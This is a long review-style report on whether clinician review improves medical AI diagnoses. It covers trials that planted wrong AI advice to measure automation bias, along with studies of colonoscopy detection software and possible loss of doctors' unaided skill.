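BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) presents the case against review, which is that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems. That contradicts an old principle of medical informatics, that a human and a computer together do better than either alone. The 2024 trial and the edits to AMIE's diagnoses support the case against review, and the first diagnoses in Madrid support it more weakly. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) write in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* that in a trial of treatment decisions, GPT-4 improved doctors' performance, but not beyond what GPT-4 achieved alone.

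Everett's trial weakens the claim that review by doctors lowers accuracy. Doctors who began with GPT-4's full answer scored close to GPT-4 itself, which suggests that much of the loss in 2024 came from how doctors used the chatbot rather than how they judged its answers. But the trial provides no evidence that their review raised accuracy.

Dose of AI's *the proof problem* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model beat emergency doctors at diagnosis in a Harvard-backed study. Doctors who review a model's diagnoses may therefore often be weaker diagnosticians than the model, but this comparison does not measure what happens when they review its answers.

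The other side replies that these tests give the machine information that someone first had to collect. In a 2025 experiment by Goh and colleagues, for example, fifty physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain and looked at a heart tracing, and some missed a subtle abnormality in the tracing. GPT-4 could not read images at the time, so the researchers gave it a text that named the abnormality. The doctors' accuracy rose by about 18 points after they saw its advice. The researchers doubt that naming the abnormality explains the gain, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without it. In an ordinary clinic, however, a doctor who missed the abnormality could not have told the chatbot about it.

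The Boston results are this side's best evidence from real patients. The doctors could examine people and read their records, and their plans were more practical. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Some of the extra tests may be worthwhile, but tests for unlikely diseases produce mostly false alarms. However, even with their extra information, the doctors' lists of diagnoses were not significantly better than AMIE's. The doctors' advantage may also shrink. In *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, Palepu (August 2026) describes a version that guides patients through a physical examination by video, so far only in simulated consultations.

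Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue more generally that clinical judgment is needed because a model learns from populations and cannot provide the certainty that a decision about one patient requires. But a doctor's judgment is uncertain too, and whether it reduces the error has to be measured. Toma and Yusupov also expect AI to fail on rare and atypical cases and leave those to clinicians. If so, a clinic would want doctors to concentrate on those cases, but it could not identify them from AMIE's confidence. Brodeur and colleagues found that this confidence rose during a conversation whether or not AMIE was approaching the right diagnosis.

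The evidence against having doctors review a chatbot's diagnosis mostly concerns choosing a diagnosis from information already written down, while the evidence in favor of doctors mostly concerns finding that information and deciding what to do about it. A clinic could reasonably ask a doctor to examine the patient and decide on the plan, but to change a strong model's diagnosis only when the examination or records reveal something the model did not have. Accountability may be a separate reason to leave the decision with the doctor.

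None of these trials measured whether patients recovered better. According to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, a nationwide randomised study of AMIE with Included Health is under way.

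## Experiments that gave clinicians wrong machine advice

In most trials of doctors with chatbots, the machine was right so often that the doctors had few errors to catch. Some researchers measure the correction rate more directly by planting errors. They falsify the machine's advice on certain cases without telling the clinicians which ones, then count how many of the false answers the clinicians correct. Others wait for the machine to make its own mistakes, which takes more cases but produces errors more like those clinicians would see in practice.

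### False suggestions on mammograms

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to record how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

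The inexperienced radiologists therefore corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and replaced about 20% of the correct ones with wrong answers. Their *d′*, which measures how well a reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones, was about zero. If the machine is wrong in 300 of every 1,000 cases, as it was here, review by inexperienced radiologists would raise errors to about 383, while review by the most experienced group would reduce them only to about 287.

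Some of these errors would do no harm, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to the same treatment. The figures also compare cases with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without advice. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than demonstrations of an effect.

A newer experiment found a much larger advantage for experience. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. About half of the estimates each resident saw were deliberately wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong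 one. Residents in their last two years did so in 90.7% and 89.3%. When the patient had cancer and the estimate was falsely reassuring, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

Senior residents resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch's most experienced radiologists, probably because the residents read written descriptions of the images, while the radiologists had to decide for themselves what the images showed. Someone who has just read a description of a suspicious lump can easily see that a low risk estimate is wrong, especially as the false estimates differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points.

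In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

### Physicians trained to question a chatbot

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary references and choose whether to read advice from GPT-4o. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

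Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with advice containing planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

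These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If the second group matched the first on those cases, it put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, 29 percentage points below the first group. That 62% is a rough estimate of how often physicians corrected wrong advice, but it overstates the rate because it includes physicians who never looked at the advice.

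Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell how much it helped. No group worked without the chatbot, so we also can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

### Agreeing with an error and being misled by it

As in the simulated consultations in Madrid, a clinician may make the same error as a machine either because of its advice or because the case misled both. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could tell these causes apart because their pathologists diagnosed every case twice, once with software and once without.

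PulmoFoundation is software that analyses microscope images of lung tissue. Eight pathologists read 658 cases, choosing, for example, between benign and malignant, or between a tumour that began in the lung and one that had spread there. Half, chosen at random, started with the software and the rest without it, and they switched after a four-week break. Their accuracy was 91.7% with the software and 83.2% without it.

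The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists' final diagnoses in those readings were as follows:

| Final diagnosis when the software was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Correct | 26 |
| Same error as the software, and also wrong without it | 81 |
| Same error as the software, but correct without it | 12 |
| A different error | 1 |

Pathologists agreed with 93 of the software's 120 errors (78%), but in 81 of those 93 readings, the same pathologist also got the case wrong without the software. In those 81 readings, the software may have failed to help the pathologist, but it probably did not mislead them. Counting agreement alone would therefore probably overstate how often the software misled pathologists.

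The 12 remaining readings are a tiny share of the total, but a pathologist could be misled only on a case they could diagnose unaided, which was true of at most 39 of the 120 readings. The pathologist therefore gave up the right diagnosis in at least 31% of those readings.

The published figures also allow a rough use of the error rule from the beginning of the report, which compares the machine errors that reviewers correct with the correct outputs they spoil. Pathologists corrected 26 of the software's 120 errors, a correction rate of 22%. With the software, they were wrong in 8.3% of readings, or about 437, including the 94 software errors they left uncorrected. In the other 343 or so, the pathologist was wrong although the software was right, a wrongful override rate of about 6.7%. Review therefore resulted in over 300 more errors than the software would have made alone.

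Automation bias can't explain that result. In at least about 320 of the 343, the pathologist was also wrong without the software, and did not adopt its correct answer when it was available. As in the Kenyan clinics, ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice.

PulmoFoundation was unusually accurate on the trial's four tasks, and review would appear more useful on tasks where the software is less accurate. In a separate study of consecutive patients, it predicted from the main tumour whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes and was wrong for 103 of 386 patients (27%). Pathologists with the same correction and override rates as in the trial would reduce those errors slightly. Guo and colleagues propose more limited savings, with a pathologist still signing every diagnosis. When the software predicts with high confidence that a biopsy or tissue examined during surgery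 is malignant, the laboratory could skip the second pathologist's review. When it confidently predicts a positive result on a laboratory stain for a tumour marker, pathologists could hold off ordering that stain, which would have deferred 44.5% of stain orders in the study of consecutive patients.

### Why a 7% rate of automation bias is hard to interpret

In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one type of genetic test needs. In 38 of the 560 assisted readings, or about 7%, an expert who had been right changed to a wrong answer that matched the AI's, which the researchers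 counted as automation bias.

By the same measure, the rate in the PulmoFoundation trial was 12 in 5,264, or 0.2%. Because this measure divides by all readings, it depends as much on the machine's accuracy as on the reviewer's judgment. Rosbach and colleagues used software that made substantial errors on about half of the images, so their experts saw many more wrong suggestions. The lower rate in the PulmoFoundation trial therefore does not mean that its pathologists were 30 times more careful.

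The software also led Rosbach's experts to correct 29 wrong answers, fewer than the 38 correct answers they changed to wrong ones. Their estimates were still closer to the truth on average when they used it. Half of the readings had a ten-second countdown. The countdown did not make experts accept wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger, with an average of 28 percentage points from the true value compared with 19 without it.

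### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) also studied a machine's own errors. They built CORA, an LLM-based system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, read CORA's answers and sources, and could then change their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

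In 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases (65%) and gave it up in 17 (35%). The 35% is close to the minimum of 31% in the PulmoFoundation trial.

Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources CORA cited supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. They were also more likely to adopt correct advice when a source seemed to support it (77%) than when none did (34%).

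Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously. The result still gives designers reason for caution about adding citations as a safety feature, because a physician can confirm that a source agrees with an answer without checking that the answer fits the patient.

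### Measured correction rates

Four of these experiments provide enough information to estimate both terms of the error rule. The table's last column shows how often a machine would have to be wrong for review by the same people to reduce errors.

| Reviewers | Machine wrong | Correction rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors per 1,000, before and after review | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
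| Dratsch, inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 20% | 20% | 300 → 383 | 51% |
| Dratsch, most experienced radiologists | 30% | 46% | 18% | 300 → 287 | 28% |
| Dusunceli Atman, early-stage residents | 50% | 45% | 23% | 500 → 387 | 33% |
| Dusunceli Atman, advanced residents | 50% | 89% | 9% | 500 → 100 | 9% |
| Guo, pathologists | 2.3% | 22% | 7% | 23 → 83 | 24% |
| Chanda, dermatology physicians | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 125 → 174 | 24% |

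These calculations use published percentages and counts, and treat all errors as equally harmful. For Chanda's physicians, the counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 cases. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of those 92 cases, and wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right.

Apart from the advanced residents, every group had a *d′* between zero and about 0.8. The hypothetical reviewer in the opening examples had a *d′* of 2.05 and broke even at a machine error rate of 3.8%. The reviewers in these experiments were much worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, so they would break even only if the machine were wrong much more often.

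Clinicians' review reduced errors in three of the six rows, and in all three the researchers had made the machine wrong in at least 30% of cases. Review increased errors in the two studies of a machine's natural errors, but clinicians in both still did much better with the machine than without it. A hospital that now relies on unaided pathologists would gain from giving them PulmoFoundation, even if they were less accurate with it than the model is alone.

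The break-even rates can change because reviewers who know that a machine is accurate can override it less often. But given these results, the burden of proof is on anyone who assumes that adding a reviewer must make an accurate machine safer.

### Judging first and noticing a failing machine

One common proposal is to make clinicians commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the case. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested it with software that gradually stopped working.

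The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests, but its advice was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their choice. The others saw the AI's answer first.

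Participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would have given 50%. They did worse than the AI in the first block. In the other three they did better than the AI, but worse than the judge-first group had done before seeing the AI's advice. The judge-first group's unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, so harder recordings or tiredness probably do not explain the fall.

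Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and the result may not hold up in another sample. But it shows that clinicians can abandon an opinion they formed before seeing the AI's answer.

After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

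Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, but experience made no difference to the results. The software's accuracy dropped suddenly to zero, which is an extreme failure. If most people miss such a failure when they look at one case at a time, a hospital can't rely on them to report a subtler one. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers also monitor the software across many patients.

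### Warning about errors and withholding them

Explaining the machine's reasoning has had disappointing results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians given systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time. When the predictions came with explanations, the clinicians were right 63.9% of the time, an improvement that could be due to chance.

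A warning about the particular case seems to work better. In 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues followed their first trial with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each answer. The score was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different model families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the cases than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

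If planted errors reduced these physicians' performance as much as in the first trial, the warnings recovered about half of the loss. The researchers call the warnings a nudge, but a red light also gives physicians a second opinion from three other models. The physicians may have become more careful, or they may have followed the better of two pieces of machine advice. The warnings would also work less well against errors that all the models share, because the raters would give those wrong answers a green light.

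The software could instead stay silent when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians who treat patients in hospital for severe breathing difficulties. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient could have several at once. The software gave a separate prediction for each. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. The other saw a message that the model deferred to them wherever a prediction was likely to do harm. For the conditions with harmful predictions, the results were:

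| | No software | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 among the rest. Practice may therefore help, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

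The method would probably work less well in a real hospital, because Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. Software in clinical use would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, and would still display errors made with high confidence.

### Telling clinicians who is responsible

If clinicians accept bad advice because they feel less responsible for it, a reminder of their responsibility might make them more careful. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this in an online experiment published in July 2026. Ninety-six Chinese physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if the two disagreed. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups with different statements about responsibility:

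| Statement about responsibility | Final diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility is dynamic, with a reminder when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no difference, which does not fit the common view that liability keeps clinicians alert. The lower score with equal responsibility could be due to chance. The improvement with the dynamic arrangement was statistically significant, and Liu and Wu attribute it to reminding people at the moment they have to choose.

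The paper does not report how often GPT-5.2 was wrong, so its results do not show that the reminders helped physicians catch the AI's errors. Physicians in the dynamic group agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than those who received no statement. If the AI was usually right, they may have scored higher simply because they accepted more of its advice. But physicians in the equal-responsibility group also revised more often and ended up with the lowest score, so accepting more advice cannot fully explain the results. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the findings need to be replicated before a hospital bases a policy on them.

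### How well these experiments represent clinics

The planted error rates are far higher than anyone would tolerate in a deployed tool. In Dratsch's study, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and in Qazi's, half of the cases had errors in the advice. Frequent errors may make participants suspicious, so they catch more than they would at work. A pathologist who sees one wrong prediction in every 44 readings, as in the PulmoFoundation trial, has less reason to keep checking. But a clinician can be misled only when the machine is wrong, so a more accurate machine should reduce the total harm from automation bias.

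Researchers can plant errors in cases that most doctors would get right, whereas a machine's own errors tend to fall on cases that people also get wrong. In 44 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, Chanda's physicians were already wrong before they saw its answer, and they corrected none of those 44. An experiment that plants errors in easy cases may therefore overstate both how many real errors clinicians would catch and how many right answers they would give up.

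Most participants worked from written cases, recordings or single images, and their mistakes hurt nobody. A clinician with a real patient can ask another question, order a test or consult a colleague, all of which would help expose a wrong answer. But that clinician may also be tired, interrupted and behind schedule, which would make a wrong answer easier to miss. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

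The samples are small, especially for the events of most interest. Physicians kept only 35% of their right answers when shown a wrong one that appeared to have support, but that figure is based on 23 cases and has a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Only 12 readings by eight pathologists met Guo and colleagues' definition of being misled. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in almost every group that received it, but a hospital should not assume that its own correction rate would match a study's.

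None of these experiments followed clinicians through months of daily use. After long use of reliable software, people may trust it more and may lose some of the skill they need to notice its errors.

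## Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back out. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, benign growths that can slowly turn into cancer. Most never do, but doctors cannot reliably tell which ones will, so they generally remove all they see.

A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma or cancer. Guidelines set a minimum rate of 25%. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer in the following years. This is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026). If the rate falls by six percentage points, 60 more patients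 in every 1,000 go home with a normal result, and their next examination may be ten years away. A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025).

Detection software analyses the camera's video as the doctor watches it and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining. The doctor then decides whether the box contains one. The software cannot mark lining that the camera never shows, so the doctor still has to look behind every fold.

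Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that in 44 randomised trials doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI software and 36.7% without it. Results in everyday practice have been less impressive. Zhou's hospital tried the software for three months, found no improvement and stopped using it. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* points out that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

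### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

Four Polish centres installed detection software for a trial in late 2021, and a processor switched it on or off automatically according to the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used this to study what doctors found when the software was off. They compared the three months before installation with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

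| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After installation, software off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After installation, software on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The main comparison is between the first two rows, which together cover 1,443 colonoscopies without AI. Detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

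The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies. Doctors found six cancers before installation and eight after. The fall in detection may therefore have been mostly in less dangerous adenomas, although the confidence interval for advanced adenomas is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half.

### Other explanations for the fall

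Every centre in the study adopted the software, so there was no control group. Any other change that winter could also have lowered detection. One large change was that Poland suspended its national programme of screening colonoscopies on January 1, 2022. The centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382.

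Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time. But the count excludes the screening examinations they no longer had to do, so it may greatly overstate the growth in their total workload.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most of the second period fell after the suspension, so the people from the waiting lists arrived at nearly the same time as the software. If they were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors had looked just as carefully. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger. The researchers did not know why doctors had referred 35% of the patients in the first period and 40%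 in the second, so they could only partly adjust for differences between the groups.

Detection on days with the software was also lower, at 25.3%, than the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved before they had any help, although this difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, or patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas while the software gave its usual modest benefit. The difference of about three points between days with and without the software could also be due to chance.

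The way the centres assigned the software is less of a problem, because they switched it on by date and doctors could not save it for difficult patients. Zhou notes that the paper does not make clear whether all the unaided patients in the second period were randomised. Zhou also regrets that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

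Detection fell most at the centre where it had been highest, from 39.7% to about 28%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression to the mean does not easily explain why detection fell at all four centres.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. Osmani wondered whether the doctors had only changed their habits. A doctor used to seeing a green box may search less actively when the AI is off, and could presumably recover quickly once aware of this. In a letter that shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining.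 Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating and say that new trials must determine whether the effect is real. That description is fair because the study cannot show that the software lowered unaided detection at these centres, although something probably did.

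If using AI did weaken doctors' unaided skill, earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit. Many of them compared colonoscopies that the same doctors performed with and without AI, and a loss of skill would have lowered the unaided results. Zhou thinks this explanation is hard to support without checking how much the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

### Three years at a Japanese hospital

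*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline. From 2021 to 2023, a Japanese centre had detection software in half its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched each patient examined with the software to a similar one examined without it, leaving 4,712 patients, half in each group.

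They tracked the doctors' performance with a cumulative sum, a running score updated after every colonoscopy. In a simple version with a target rate of 25%, a doctor gains 0.75 points for each colonoscopy in which they find an adenoma and loses 0.25 for each in which they do not. After 100 patients, a doctor who found adenomas in 25 has a score of zero, one who found them in 30 has +5, and one who found them in 20 has −5. On a graph, the score rises while the doctor is above the target and falls while the doctor is below it, so a bend in the line shows roughly when performance changed, which an average for the whole period would hide.

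Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before the software was introduced improved over time, even in rooms without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change in those rooms.

The Japanese study's length may explain part of the difference from the Polish results. Over three years, doctors gain experience and could improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which might conceal a loss of skill. A brief dip while they adjusted to the software would also have little effect on the overall result. The Polish study could detect a dip but could not show whether it lasted. The Japanese study covered a single centre and excluded examinations by novices, and its team included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out.

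More worryingly, Henry and East noticed that invasive cancers in the Japanese data made up 1.8% of findings without the software and 0.7% with it. They suggested that the software's boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by Okumura's team, gives the counts as 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it. The percentages appear to be shares of all the growths found, not of patients, because 31 of 2,356 patients would be 1.3%. The many extra small growths found with the software would therefore have lowered its percentage. Even so, chance would produce a gap as large as 31 to 16 only about one time in 25.

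The reply attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between patients, since the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across and doctors should not need a green box to see them. This explanation seems plausible, but Henry and East have a broader point. If software raises the detection rate by finding tiny adenomas, the rate may no longer show how carefully a doctor searches, making it a poorer measure of skill.

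### Taking the software away in Norway

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 measured how doctors performed after losing the software altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The trial counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which, unlike counting adenomas, does not require a laboratory result.

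| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. This result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. A count of larger polyps would also miss a decline confined to the smallest ones.

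Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing: the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A loss of vigilance that lasts only while a doctor is using AI regularly would produce both results. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the difference is unlikely to come from rival research groups.

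### Trainees who learn with the software

An expert who loses a skill may be able to recover it, but a trainee who has always worked with green boxes may never acquire it. A before-and-after comparison could not reveal this because the trainee would have no earlier unaided performance to compare. The Polish study provides no evidence on trainees. According to the editorial about the Japanese study, the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in the Polish study were veterans.

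In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's boxes instead of polyps. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. They add that current software cannot replace the habits trainees need to develop, because it does not warn doctors who leave part of the lining unseen or withdraw the camera too fast.

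The most direct evidence suggests that training with AI does not weaken unaided skill. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish doctors who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%).

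The researchers suggest that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught trainees to inspect the bowel more carefully. In *Training future endoscopists* (2026), 53 of 88 American trainees thought the software made examinations longer, and 49 of those 53 said this was because doctors double-checked false alerts.

The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors. Detection rates among trainees ranged from 14% to 36% in an earlier study, so a gap of five points between two groups of three could easily reflect who was in them or who taught them. The Norwegian trial's less experienced doctors also kept their skills, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer after its removal. These early results do not support the fear that trainees will never learn to work unaided, though that fear remains reasonable.

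### What a reviewer without the skill can add

In colonoscopy, a doctor confirming the AI's output rejects any box it has drawn where there is no polyp, and also finds the polyps it has missed. Finding missed polyps requires the ability to diagnose unaided.

Suppose the software misses 10 of every 100 adenomas that appear on the screen, and a skilled doctor would spot 7 of those 10. Together they miss 3. If the doctor's skill declines enough to spot only 4, they miss 6. If the doctor stops searching and looks only at the boxes the software draws, they miss all 10. That doctor may still be useful for steering the camera and removing polyps, but no longer provides an independent check on what the software misses.

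A hospital might not notice the loss of skill, because the software would still find the other 90. The loss would become obvious only when the software failed. In the Science Media Centre's collection of comments, computer scientist Catherine Menon gives the example of a cyberattack. A gradual failure would be worse, because the doctors best placed to report it would have stopped looking.

Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in colonoscopy to calculators and autopilots, which also took over skills that people once practised constantly. The comparison is fair for a machine so reliable that its remaining errors hardly matter, but a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the machine's errors has to maintain their skill at doing so.

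### AI-free practice and separate audits

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors regularly work or train in simulation with the software off, and that hospitals audit results with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov want AI-free sessions and formal tests of competence for trainees. Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing and nudges. None of them cites a trial showing that any of these measures preserves colonoscopy skill, and nobody appears to have compared doctors who have regular AI-free sessions with those who do not.

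The existing studies give limited evidence on whether practising without AI preserves skill. The Polish centres turned the software off on certain dates, and doctors did 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period without it. If AI did reduce their skill, working unaided nearly half the time was not enough to prevent the loss. In Japan, where half of the rooms had no software, unaided detection held up. Neither study was designed to test AI-free practice, but the Polish result is a reason to doubt that an occasional session would be enough.

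Doctors may also miss more adenomas in AI-free sessions with real patients. If the software works as well as it did in the randomised trials, they would find adenomas in about 80 fewer patients per 1,000 without it. Practising on simulations instead avoids this risk to patients.

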